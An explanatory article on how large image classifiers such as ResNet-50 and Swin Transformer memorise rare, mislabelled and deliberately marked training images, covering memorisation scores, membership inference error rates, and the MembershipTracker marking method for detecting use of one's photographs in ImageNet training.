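# How large image classifiers memorise rare and out-of-distribution training images

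## What it means for an image classifier to memorise a training image

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "bobsled", "teapot" or "whippet". From labelled training photographs it learns mostly general features, such as the outline of a sled or the texture of short fur, but it also learns some details of single photographs. When a training image looks like almost nothing else in its class, the network may come to label it correctly only because it was in the training set, which researchers call memorisation. Memorisation matters for privacy because an outsider can sometimes detect that a particular picture was used in training. It also matters for the theory of learning. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) call the distinction between memorisation and generalisation,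 the ability to label new images correctly, somewhat artificial, though teachers often present the two as opposites.

### The dataset and the training

Most large-scale experiments on memorisation use ImageNet-1k, the dataset of a yearly competition that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* how they searched Flickr and other search engines, in several languages, for pictures of 1,000 kinds of object, then paid crowd workers to confirm that each picture showed the right object. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class, each with exactly one label. Researchers usually report accuracy on a further 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, which are not used for training. Some of the classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. *Introduction to Computer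 Vision* (2026) recounts that the competition dropped its classification track after 2017 because the winning error rates had become so low.

Measuring memorisation takes many training runs, and each run on ImageNet takes a lot of compute. Much of the detailed work therefore uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two much smaller datasets with ten and a hundred classes respectively. Each has 50,000 training images, 32 pixels square. Results on them may not carry over to ImageNet.

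Training starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of images, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number for how wrong the outputs were. The usual loss for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of about 3. After the last batch, training begins another pass through the dataset. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used batches of 256 images for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes over ImageNet. Even a very unusual photograph can therefore shift the weights towards its own label about 120 times, although random cropping and mirroring change its pixels a little from one pass to the next.

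Training accuracy is the fraction of training images that the trained network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the same fraction for images outside the training set. The two can differ widely. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet and got 100% training accuracy but 65% test accuracy.

Two networks come up repeatedly in the ImageNet experiments. ResNet-50, designed by He and colleagues, uses convolution, in which small filters, mostly no larger than 3 by 3 positions, slide across the image and apply the same weights everywhere. Its 50 layers form blocks, and a shortcut adds each block's input to its output, so the block needs to learn only a correction. Swin Transformer (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses attention instead. It cuts the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and updates each patch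 with a weighted mixture of the patches around it, where the weights depend on what the patches contain. Attention over the whole image would take too much computation, so each layer mixes patches only within windows of 7 by 7 patches. The next layer shifts the windows by three patches, which lets information cross the old borders. Liu and colleagues trained for 300 passes over the training images. Their smallest version needs about as much computation as ResNet-50 and reaches 81.3% accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. Because the two designs differ this much, an effect that appears in both is unlikely to be due to convolution.

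### Four kinds of unusual image

"Unusual" covers several things that experiments need to keep apart.

An atypical image has the right label but looks unlike most of its class. In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) show two CIFAR-10 photographs of horses, one typical and one atypical. They added random noise to the internal activations of a trained ResNet-18 and recorded the predicted class over many runs. The model still mostly predicted "horse" for the typical photograph even at the higher noise level, but its prediction for the atypical one soon changed to "bird" or "airplane".

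A mislabelled image may look ordinary, such as a photograph of a whippet labelled as another slender breed. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found five wrong labels. At that rate, the training set would contain roughly 4,000 mislabelled images, though an estimate based on only five errors is uncertain.

An out-of-distribution image is of a kind that the source of the data would almost never produce. In *Anonymity Unveiled*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) made such images out of 16 stripes, each in one of 11 colours picked at random. An image search for "teapot" would not return one of these patterns. An atypical teapot is still a teapot, and the test images may include other atypical teapots, but they would not naturally include anything similar to a pattern of random stripes.

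A marked image is a training image that someone has altered on purpose, so that its effect on the network can be detected later. Chen and Pattabiraman wanted to give ordinary people a way to find out whether a company had trained on their pictures. Their recipe has two steps. They first blend the photograph with a striped image,

marked image = 0.7 × photograph + 0.3 × stripes,

and then add a faint computer-generated texture that changes no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. A viewer can still recognise the subject, and the label stays correct. For the study of memorisation, marked images have a great practical advantage over natural oddities: the experimenter decides how many there are and knows exactly which ones they are.

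### Three things called memorisation

*What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) lists six definitions of memorisation from the literature, and Usynin and colleagues describe the existing definitions as partly in conflict. Three definitions are enough to follow the experiments on ImageNet.

One way a classifier can memorise a training image is by fitting an arbitrary label to it. Suppose an experimenter assigns labels at random, so that a teapot is labelled "whippet" and a sled "volcano". No general pattern connects these labels with their images, so a network that reproduces them must have retained the individual pairings. Networks can do this at scale, reaching over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet even when the labels are completely random. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) treated this result as one of the facts that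 needed explaining.

Feldman also gave the second definition, which works for real labels. It compares networks whose training set contains the image with networks whose training set lacks it and is otherwise the same:

mem = P(correct | image in training) − P(correct | image left out)

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. If 95 of 100 networks label a photograph correctly after training on it, and only 20 of 100 do so without it, the memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Training on the rest of the dataset was usually not enough to label this photograph correctly. There is no natural cut-off for calling an image memorised. Feldman mentions 0.5 as an example, while Feldman and Zhang (2020) used 0.25 for their experiments in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*.

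Some invented but realistic numbers show how the score behaves:

| Training image | Correct when in training | Correct when left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical photograph | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Odd photograph | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Odd photograph whose near-copy stays in the training set | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Photograph with a random label | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Photograph that the network fails to fit | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

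So a low score can mean that the image was easy, that it was too hard to fit, or that another training image had the same effect on the classifier.

Feldman notes that the average score over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. This is because the probability of a correct label for a left-out image, averaged over the training set, is the accuracy on unseen images. For the ResNet-50 of Carlini and colleagues, which has a gap of 35 points, the average score must be near 0.35. A network could reach that average by memorising every image a little or by memorising a third of them almost completely, and only scores for single images can distinguish these cases. Feldman and Zhang estimated that computing those scores directly from the definition would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images, so they approximated them using networks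 trained on random subsets.

Under the third meaning, detectable membership, an image is memorised if someone who can query the trained network, but has no access to the training set, can tell from the outputs whether the image was used in training. Any kind of trace that the image leaves in the network counts, as long as it makes this possible.

The three often agree. A photograph with a random label usually has a high score, and its loss drops sharply once it enters the training set. They can also disagree, and the near-copy in the table is the simplest case. If the training set contains two almost identical shots of a teapot in the shape of a camel, the network may have retained that strange object in full detail. Yet each shot scores only 0.02, because the network can learn the label from one when the other is missing. When both are removed, accuracy on them falls to 0.20. An outsider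 could not easily tell whether one particular shot was in the training set either, because its loss would be low in both cases. If both shots carried the same wrong label, the network would have fitted an arbitrary label while the score stayed near zero. Feldman and Zhang found such pairs in standard datasets, where near-duplicates and photographs from a single session were split between the training and test images. Whether the score's insensitivity to copies is a defect depends on the purpose. Usynin and colleagues report an argument that it makes the score more suitable for finding rare images, since an image with a near-copy is less rare.

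Conversely, an image can have a memorisation score of zero and still be detectable as a training image. Suppose every network labels a photograph correctly, but assigns the right class a probability of 0.70 if the photograph was left out of training and 0.999 if it was included. Accuracy on the photograph is the same in both cases, so the score is zero. However, the loss falls from 0.36 to 0.001, and if it varies little between training runs, that drop reveals that the photograph was in the training set. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) makes the general point that the memorisation score is coarser than a comparison of whole loss distributions because it considers only the chance of a correct label.

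### Membership inference and its two error rates

Membership inference means judging from a network's outputs whether given data were used to train it. Training lowers the loss on the training images, so the simplest test is to compute the loss on an image and classify the image as a member of the training set if the loss is below some threshold.

Two numbers describe the quality of such a test: the true positive rate, which is the fraction of members it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the fraction of non-members it flags. The true positive rate means little without the false positive rate, because a test that flags every image has a true positive rate of 100%.

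Suppose a tester has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Test A flags 600 of the members and 400 of the non-members, so its true positive rate is 60% and its false positive rate is 40%. Since 400 of its 1,000 flags are wrong, no single flag could support an accusation. Test B flags only 50 members and one non-member. Its true positive rate is 5%, but its false positive rate is 0.1%, and 50 of its 51 flags are right. Test B therefore gives far more useful evidence that the network has retained particular images. Even its false positive rate is too high for some uses, though. If the same 1,000 members were hidden among a million non-members, Test B would produce about 1,000 false flags alongside the 50 true ones.

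Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this problem by applying the simple loss test to a ResNet with 92% test accuracy, trained on half of CIFAR-10. The test was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the test should have been most reliable, only 48% were members, slightly worse than chance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the test identified no members. This is probably because many photographs are so easy that a good network gives them a tiny loss without having trained on them. An odd photograph whose loss drops from 3 to 0.3 when the network trains on it may have a high memorisation score and still go unnoticed, since plenty of easy non-members have losses well below 0.3.

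Their own, stronger test allows for this by comparing the network's loss on each image with the losses of other networks on the same image, some trained with it and some without. The memorisation score uses almost the same comparison, but with right and wrong answers instead of losses. The amount of memorisation a membership experiment finds therefore depends on the test as well as the network. According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), methods with high false positive rates cannot measure memorisation exactly.

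Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Chen and Pattabiraman mostly set the false positive rate at 0%, because a false positive in their setting means falsely accusing a company. The precision of a measured 0% depends on how many non-members the tester tried. If none of 1,000 independent non-members is flagged, the underlying rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

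## Marked images in full ImageNet training: ResNet-50 and Swin Transformer

MembershipTracker, which Chen and Pattabiraman presented at the computer-security conference CCS in 2025, combines their marking recipe with a membership test. A contributor, meaning anyone whose pictures end up in the training set, needs only to alter the pictures before posting them, and later to send images to the finished network and read its outputs. The contributor cannot choose the labels, see anyone else's data or train other networks for comparison. Without comparison networks, the contributor cannot use the stronger test of Carlini and colleagues. Even with 128 comparison networks, that test caught only 27.21% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when Chen and Pattabiraman tried it on CIFAR-100.

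The tool was also tested on the full ImageNet dataset with ResNet-50 and Swin Transformer, and it detected every contributor with no false alarms. It is less clear what the two networks had retained.

### Building the test on CIFAR-100

Chen and Pattabiraman developed the method on a WideResNet-28-4, a residual network with wide layers, which they trained on 25,000 CIFAR-100 images. One hundred contributors, one per class, each supplied 25 of these images, which was 0.1% of the training set per contributor and 10% in total.

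| What the contributors do to their images | Loss used by the test | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Single image | 1.28% |
| Replace them with random colour stripes | Single image | 100% |
| Blend in the stripes at 30% weight | Single image | 16.44% |
| Blend in the stripes and add Perlin noise | Single image | 57.8% |
| Blend in the stripes and add Perlin noise | Average over 25 images | 100% |

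On unmodified photographs, the test is barely better than flagging 1% of all images at random, because too many photographs that were never in the training set have a very low loss. Carlini and colleagues had the same problem.

Replacing the photographs with stripes removes these easy non-members. Random stripes don't resemble a lobster, so a network will usually give a striped pattern a high loss under the label "lobster" unless it has trained on that pattern. To fit the label, the network has to memorise the pairing, much as it would with a random label. Detection is perfect, but the contributor has to post stripes instead of photographs.

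Blending the stripes into the photograph is a compromise. With the photograph at 70% weight and the stripes at 30%, a person can still see the lobster, but the network can also lower its training loss by using the lobster and ignoring the stripes. The true positive rate falls to 16.44%. Blending in photographs from TinyImageNet or faces from CelebA worked about as well as blending in stripes.

The faint texture in the recipe is Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics. Its formula adds up a basic noise function *p* at finer and finer scales and passes the sum through a sine, which turns smooth blotches into distinct bands:

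S(x, y) = Σ p(2ⁿ⁻¹x/λ₁, 2ⁿ⁻¹y/λ₂), summed over n = 1, …, Ω

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ · S(x, y))

Here x and y are the pixel's coordinates, the wavelengths λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the largest blotches, Ω is the number of scales, and φ controls how closely the bands are packed. The contributor draws a new texture for every image but uses the same stripes on all of their images.

Earlier research had found that such textures can make trained networks misclassify images, as an attacker's computed noise does, but can be made without access to any network. Chen and Pattabiraman argue that the texture suppresses the photograph's own features, so the network has to rely on the stripes to get the label right during training. Uniform random noise worked less well, which fits their explanation. But the non-members in the comparison also carry the texture, which makes them harder to classify. Part of the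 rise from 16.44% to 57.8% may therefore come from having fewer easily classified non-members, rather than from stronger memorisation of the members.

The marks reduce image quality somewhat and remain visible on close inspection. Compared with the originals, the fully marked photographs score 0.84 on SSIM, a measure of similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Blending alone scores 0.89, and replacement by stripes scores 0.09.

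### The set-based test

The last step changes the test and leaves the images alone. Some marked non-members still have a low loss by luck, and a single-image test has to set its threshold below nearly all of them. It is much rarer for 25 non-members to have low losses together. The set-based test makes use of this:

1. The contributor fixes an acceptable false positive rate α.
2. The contributor collects photographs that the network has not trained on, sorts them into groups the size of their own set, and marks each group as a separate imaginary contributor would, with new stripes and textures.
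3. For each of these groups, the contributor queries the network and averages the losses.
4. The threshold *c* is the value below which a fraction α of the group averages fall. For α = 0, it is the lowest average of all.
5. The contributor averages the losses on their own marked images and concludes that the network trained on them if the average is below *c*.

Averaging makes a large difference even when each image carries only a weak signal. Suppose that losses are independent and follow a bell curve, and that training on an image lowers its loss by some fraction of the curve's standard deviation. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the true positive rates would be:

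| Drop in loss per image | 1 image | 25 images | 125 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 0.5% | 28% | 99% |
| 1 standard deviation | 2% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The images in a group share a class and a pattern, so their losses are not independent and the true gain is smaller, though still large. When catching every marked member on CIFAR-100, the single-image test had a false positive rate of 7.97%, while the set-based test had no false positives. Averaging also works without marks. With 15 ordinary photographs per contributor, the set-based test caught every contributor at a false positive rate of 0.34%.

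### The ImageNet run

For ImageNet, Chen and Pattabiraman used 1,000 contributors, one per class, with 125 marked images each. Each contributor supplied just under 0.01% of the 1.28 million training images, and together they supplied 125,000, or nearly 10%. Between a tenth and a sixth of the images in each class carried the same stripes, depending on the size of the class.

ResNet-50 reached 75.09% accuracy and Swin Transformer 80.29%, each less than one percentage point below its accuracy without marks. For both networks, the set-based test had a true positive rate of 100% at a false positive rate of 0%. On their laboratory's website, Chen and Pattabiraman list the paper with the badge "Results Reproduced", which conferences award when reviewers obtain the main results using the authors' code.

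In the standard set-up, the measured rate of 0% comes from 5,000 imaginary contributors, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.06%. This upper limit should be somewhat higher, because Chen and Pattabiraman drew their photographs with replacement from a limited pool, and the same photograph can appear in several groups.

Detection scores are 100% for both ResNet-50 and Swin Transformer, which establishes that the effect does not depend on convolution. Because 100% is the maximum, the scores cannot be used to compare how strongly the two networks memorise. One could have a far larger gap between member and non-member losses than the other and still get the same score. On CIFAR-100, six convolutional designs, from GoogLeNet to DenseNet, also all reached 100%. Ranking the two architectures would require the losses themselves, or conditions hard enough for detection to start failing. The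 harder ImageNet runs, with fewer marked images per contributor, used only ResNet-50.

The ImageNet scores are also for groups of images. Chen and Pattabiraman report no single-image rate for ImageNet, and with 125 images to average, a modest drop in loss per image could be enough for a perfect score. Each of the 1,000 groups left a detectable trace in the network, but the scores don't establish whether each of the 125,000 images did.

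### Single images or a shared pattern

All 125 images of a contributor carry the same stripes and, because they come from one class, the same label. A network could therefore learn to predict "teapot" from the stripes alone. This would give a low loss on all 125 images even if the network retained nothing about any particular teapot. The comparison groups carry new stripes, which the network has not learned to associate with a label, so their losses would be high and the test would work perfectly.

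Learning such a rule is memorisation only in a loose sense. Feldman's memorisation score measures the effect of leaving one image out of training. If one of the 125 marked teapots is left out, the network still learns the rule from the other 124 and labels the missing one correctly, so that image's score is close to zero. This is the same problem as with near-copies, except that here the images share only the stripes.

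Networks learn rules of this kind from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a handful of training images from one class of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion (clothing) or CIFAR-10. After training, they added the same pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. With a strong random-noise pattern, one to three marked images among 50,000 or more were enough to raise the count substantially. Patterns that covered the whole image, as stripes do, were generally easier to learn than small local ones. On CIFAR-10, randomly shifting the images during training did not prevent the effect.

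The test images were new, so memory of single photographs cannot explain the result. Yang and colleagues call it "partial memorization". They also describe a case from earlier work in which the training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and the classifier then gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any picture with a pink background. A classifier can thus learn a rule from a single image, and the rule can reveal that the image was in the training set. On ImageNet, a contributor supplies 125 examples of the rule.

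MembershipTracker also gives some hints that the network learns the stripes as a shared pattern. Detection gets weaker when each contributor marks fewer images, and one of the two reasons Chen and Pattabiraman give is that the stripes then appear in fewer training images. If the network retained each photograph separately, having more photographs with the same stripes should not help detection.

Chen and Pattabiraman also re-ran a rival method by Emily Wenger and colleagues, which overlays a contributor's mark on photographs from other classes and checks whether the network shifts towards the contributor's class. On CIFAR-100, the method caught 99.63% of the marks that had been in training, but when Chen and Pattabiraman computed false positives properly, they found that it also flagged 35.8% of marks that had not. With a stricter threshold, the rates were 86.4% and 1.9%. The marks in this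 test were ImageNet photographs blended into the images, and they were stronger than MembershipTracker's stripes, so these rates do not apply to the stripes. The results still show that a mark can easily become tied to a class on a WideResNet-sized problem such as CIFAR-100.

Two things vary at once in MembershipTracker's basic comparison: whether the network has seen the photograph, and whether it has seen the stripes. There are four combinations, and the published results cover three of them. These are the accuracies on marked images in the smaller experiments:

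| | Stripes in the training set | New stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph in the training set | 100% | under 30% |
| Photograph not in the training set | not reported | 22.02% |

The figure at the top right comes from a check on what happens if a contributor's supposed non-members were in the training set. The network labelled more than 99% of these photographs correctly in their original form. When Chen and Pattabiraman added new stripes and textures, it labelled fewer than 30% correctly, and the set-based test still made no errors. Training on a photograph evidently helps the network little when the stripes are unfamiliar, so the low loss on members must depend on the stripes.

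This does not show that the stripes are sufficient. The network might have retained particular combinations of photograph and stripes, in which case a new teapot with familiar stripes would be as hard to classify as any other non-member. Testing the empty cell, unseen images of the class with the contributor's own stripes, would settle this. Accuracy near 100% would mean that the network had learned a rule about the stripes, accuracy near 22% would mean that it had retained individual marked images, and a value in between would mean some of each. This control would take little work on ImageNet, where each class has 50 validation images. An experimenter could stamp them with that class's stripes, add fresh textures and run them through the existing networks.

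One published experiment includes such images, but only mixed with others. Five contributors each marked 50 images, and Chen and Pattabiraman assumed that the company trained on only some of them. A contributor would not know which ones, so the test averages the loss over all 50 of their images.

| Share of each contributor's images used in training | False positive rate at 100% true positives | Loss of accuracy, in points |
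|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.00% | 0.12 |
| 70% | 0.00% | 4.83 |
| 50% | 0.34% | 12.34 |
| 40% | 0.84% | 14.76 |
| 30% | 2.42% | 21.37 |

The false positive rate rose when some marked images were left out of training, which is evidence that the network had learned more than a rule about the stripes. The left-out images carry the same stripes and the same label as the others, so if the network had learned only that rule, their losses should have been just as low and the rate would have stayed near zero. At 30%, only 15 images remain to teach the rule, but this probably doesn't explain the rise. In another CIFAR-100 experiment, with 15 marked images per contributor and all of them in the training set, the false positive rate was 0.00%. The 35 left-out images were therefore probably raising the average loss, because the network had retained something about the 15 that it had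 not learned about the 35.

It is unclear how much the model retained. At 30%, only 15 of the 50 images in the average were in training, yet the test still made only 2.42% false positives. The rule may have kept the losses on the left-out images fairly low, or 15 very low losses may be enough to lower the average of all 50. Separate averages for the used and unused images would distinguish these explanations.

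The accuracy column also shows a drop of 12 points, which could not come from removing some of five contributors' images from a training set of 25,000. The drops match quite closely what happens to the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 when the whole training set shrinks. Its accuracy was 66.34% with 25,000 images, 58.99% with 15,000 and 50.28% with 10,000. Apparently the experiment reduced every contributor's data, so the networks in the lower rows were also worse at classifying in general.

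*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes a cleaner design. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski toss a fair coin for each of many test examples to decide whether it enters the training set, train the network once, and then try to guess the tosses from its scores. With marked images, the coin tosses would randomly split each contributor's pictures into a used and an unused half with the same stripes. The difference in loss between the halves would measure how well the network remembers single images, and the difference between the unused half and similar photographs with new stripes would measure how well it has learned the rule. One training run would give both measurements for all 1,000 contributors.

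The evidence so far suggests that both are present on CIFAR-100 and that the stripes account for much of the effect. The proportions on ImageNet are unknown.

### Whether a membership test can prove training use

Researchers disagree about whether membership inference can ever prove that a company used someone's pictures. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on your data, as the title continues, argue that it usually cannot. Their argument is about the false positive rate. To convince a judge, the owner of an image *x* has to show that the evidence would be unlikely if the company had not used *x*:

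false positive rate = P(test flags *x* | network trained without *x*).

The probability is over training runs, so a researcher can estimate it by training many networks without *x*. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial network, because the training set is secret and training is expensive. Testers therefore substitute a different quantity, the number of false alarms when they run the test on the one network they have, using other images that they know were not in its training set.

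Zhang and colleagues give an example of how far apart the two quantities can be. Suppose that when *x* is left out of training, half of all runs produce a network with loss 0 on *x* and the other half produce one with loss 1. The loss on every other unused image is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 will wrongly flag *x* half the time but never flag the other unused images, so the tester reports a false positive rate of 0%.

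The published set-based test sets its threshold this way, using one network and other people's photographs. A contributor might own 125 unusually clear pictures of teapots, which any good network would classify more easily than the comparison groups, even with the stripes added. The measured 0% would then be weak evidence about the risk of a false accusation in that contributor's case. This does not undermine MembershipTracker as an experiment. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference as a research tool when the experimenter controls the training data.

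They also describe a test that avoids the problem. The owner draws *x* at random from a large set of alternatives before publishing it. Later the owner computes the network's loss on *x* and on the alternatives, and ranks them. If *x* is among the *k* lowest out of *N*, the owner concludes that the network trained on it, and

false positive rate ≤ *k*/*N*.

For any network, at most *k* of the *N* alternatives can rank in the lowest *k* places, so a random draw that had no effect on the network has a probability of at most *k*/*N* of landing there. This holds even if the network behaves oddly on certain images, and it requires no retraining.

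MembershipTracker is close to meeting these conditions. With 16 stripes in 11 colours there are 11¹⁶, or about 46 million billion, possible patterns, and contributors pick theirs at random. But the comparison has to change. The contributor should mark the same photographs again with, say, 999 other randomly drawn patterns and new textures. If the published version has the lowest average loss of the 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. Easy photographs would no longer be a problem, because they would be equally easy under every pattern.

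The contributor must also be able to show that the draw was random and came before training, for instance by depositing the pattern with a third party. Otherwise they could search for a pattern that happens to score well on the trained network and present it as the one they drew. Publishing the mark must also not affect the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Harry Potter. Even if J.K. Rowling had drawn the hero's name at random from a list, a language model that had never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the other names, because many other web pages mention it. Random stripes are safer because people have little reason to discuss or imitate them.

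Randomly drawn marks can therefore answer the objection, though the published test would need this modification to benefit from them. The shared pattern doesn't weaken a proof of use, because a network that has learned to associate a contributor's secret stripes with "teapot" must have trained on images with those stripes.

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, reach a similar view in a study of image generators. They argue that the exact tests in this field are exact because of randomisation before training, and that without it, the similarity of the comparison images to the tested image is an assumption. That assumption can fail badly. When they tested whether a generator had reproduced an image by ranking it among random other images, they got 596 false discoveries among 2,365 control images.

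Huang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models*, randomise each image separately. The owner makes two versions of each photograph, one with a faint mark added and one with the same mark subtracted, then tosses a coin to decide which to publish and keeps the other secret. After training, a membership test scores both versions. If the network never trained on the photographs, the published version will score higher in about half of the pairs, because it was chosen at random. With 25 pairs, it would score higher in 20 or more only 0.2% of the time. The actual procedure examines the pairs one after another and stops when the evidence is sufficient, and its false positive rate is provably below a limit that the owner chooses.

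This design also avoids the shared-pattern objection. Each photograph has its own mark, and the coin decides whether the owner adds or subtracts it, so the published images have no common pattern for the network to learn. If the network favours the published versions, it must have retained something about individual images. Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with marked images as 10% of the training set, and detected the use of the data in all 20 runs on each dataset, with the false-positive rate limited to 5%. On CIFAR-100, with full outputs and known labels, the procedure needed only about 95 pairs on average. When the training set contained none of the published images, it raised no false alarms in 20 runs.

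The method of Huang and colleagues is less sensitive than MembershipTracker when marked images make up a small share of the training set. Chen and Pattabiraman tested it on CIFAR-100, varying the share made up of one owner's marked images. It detected every case at 1% but only 20% of cases at 0.1%, the share at which MembershipTracker detected every contributor. When the network returned labels without probabilities, the detection rate at 0.1% was only 5%, which is no better than chance because the permitted false positive rate was also 5%.

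*Data Taggants* (2024) describes another test that uses secret keys and yields p-values, and applies it at ImageNet scale to both residual networks and vision transformers. In that test, however, one party owns the entire dataset and alters 0.1% of it, or about 1,280 images, ten times as many as a MembershipTracker contributor has.

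## How memorisation changes with the share of marked images

Chen and Pattabiraman repeated their ImageNet experiment on ResNet-50 with fewer marked images per contributor. With 63 images instead of 125, the set-based test still detected every contributor and raised no false alarms. With 32 images, it missed some contributors but still detected more than 75% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. They report no similar results for Swin Transformer, so the number of images at which detection would start to fail on that model is unknown.

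These numbers of images are tiny fractions of ImageNet, but only if one counts a single contributor. The network trained on the marks of 1,000 contributors at once:

| Marked images per contributor | Share of training set, one contributor | Share of an average class | Share of training set, all contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 0.0098% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 63 | 0.0049% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 32 | 0.0025% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

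The last two columns match because each class has one contributor. In the smallest class, with 732 images, the share of marked images falls from 17% to 4.4%. Even in the last run, about one in forty images with a given label carries the same stripes, which is common enough that learning them would help the network recognise the class. Chen and Pattabiraman report no ImageNet run with a single contributor.

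### Why detection weakens

Chen and Pattabiraman say the decline happens because the network learns the stripes less well when fewer training images contain them, and because the test has fewer losses to average.

Shorter averages could produce the whole ImageNet decline by themselves. Suppose again that losses are independent and follow a bell curve, and that training lowers the loss on each marked image by *d* standard deviations. With *n* images per contributor and a false positive rate of 0.1%,

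true positive rate = Φ(d√n − 3.09),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A drop of *d* = 0.67 gives a true positive rate of about 75% with 32 images. If *d* stays the same, the rate is about 99% with 63 images and over 99.9% with 125. The three ImageNet results are therefore compatible with a network that retained each marked image equally well in all three runs.

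Smaller experiments on CIFAR-100 can separate the two causes. One hundred contributors each supplied between 5 and 25 of the 25,000 training images. Chen and Pattabiraman set the threshold so that the test identified every member. The table gives the resulting false positive rates.

| Images per contributor | Share, one contributor | Unmarked images, average loss | Marked images, average loss | Marked images, single loss |
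|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10% | – | 0.00% | 7.97% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 0.34% | 0.00% | 20.47% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 1.54% | 0.18% | 36.09% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 7.18% | 0.64% | – |

The column for unmarked images shows the effect of averaging. Without marks, a contributor's photographs are ordinary training images, and whether the contributor owns 5 of them or 15 doesn't affect the network. Only the number of images averaged changes, and the false positive rate rises about twentyfold.

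The single-loss column shows the effect of weaker learning, because that test averages nothing. Its false positive rate rises from 7.97% to 36.09% as the number of images with the same stripes falls from 25 to 10, even though having fewer members to catch should make the task easier. This is most likely because the network fits each marked image less closely when fewer others share its stripes, and Chen and Pattabiraman did find higher losses. Both causes are therefore real on CIFAR-100, but the ImageNet detection rates are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

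Marking helps most when a contributor has few pictures. With 5 images per contributor, it lowers the false positive rate from 7.18% to 0.64%. The mark combines stripes with a faint texture. Stripes alone lower the rate to 4.62%, and the texture alone lowers it to 1.8%. The texture's larger effect is a little surprising because the textures, unlike the stripes, never repeat. The network may have retained individual textures, or the textures may only have made the comparison images harder to classify.

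Neither the number of marked images nor their share predicts detection by itself. Fifteen images per contributor (6% of the class) were enough for a perfect score on CIFAR-100, while 32 (about 2.5% of the class) were too few on ImageNet. In another CIFAR-100 run, five images per contributor gave perfect detection in a training set of 5,000 images (a share of 0.1%), but five images in a training set of 25,000 gave some false positives. That comparison is loose, because the run with 5,000 images had far fewer contributors to detect and its network reached only 36% test accuracy.

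### The cost of many contributors

Adding contributors while keeping 25 images for each raises the share of marked images without making any one pattern rarer. On CIFAR-100, Chen and Pattabiraman increased the number of contributors from 20 to 500, at which point half the training set was marked and each class contained about five different sets of stripes. Detection stayed at 100% true positives and 0% false positives, so the patterns did not interfere with each other, but accuracy on ordinary test images fell.

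Chen and Pattabiraman also trained networks on smaller unmarked datasets, which reached 66.75% accuracy with 25,000 images, 63.89% with 20,000, 59.82% with 15,000 and 50.37% with 10,000. Interpolating between these figures gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy the network would lose if trained without the marked images. Comparing this estimate with the loss above helps show how much of that loss comes from the marks themselves.

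| Contributors | Share of training set, all contributors | Reported loss of accuracy, in points | Estimated loss if the images were deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.44 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 5% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.39 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 20% | 2.32 | 2.9 |
| 300 | 30% | 4.47 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 50% | 8.93 | 11.7 |

Up to 300 contributors, the two columns are close. The network apparently learns little about ordinary lobsters from a marked photograph of one, as one would expect if it used the stripes to get the label right. The texture may also hide useful features. Small differences in the table mean little, since accuracy was 0.41 points lower even in the main experiment, where very few images carried marks. The last estimate is probably too high, because accuracy falls faster and faster as the dataset shrinks and a straight line between two points ignores this.

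On ImageNet, marking nearly 10% of the images cost less than one point for either network.

### Radioactive data

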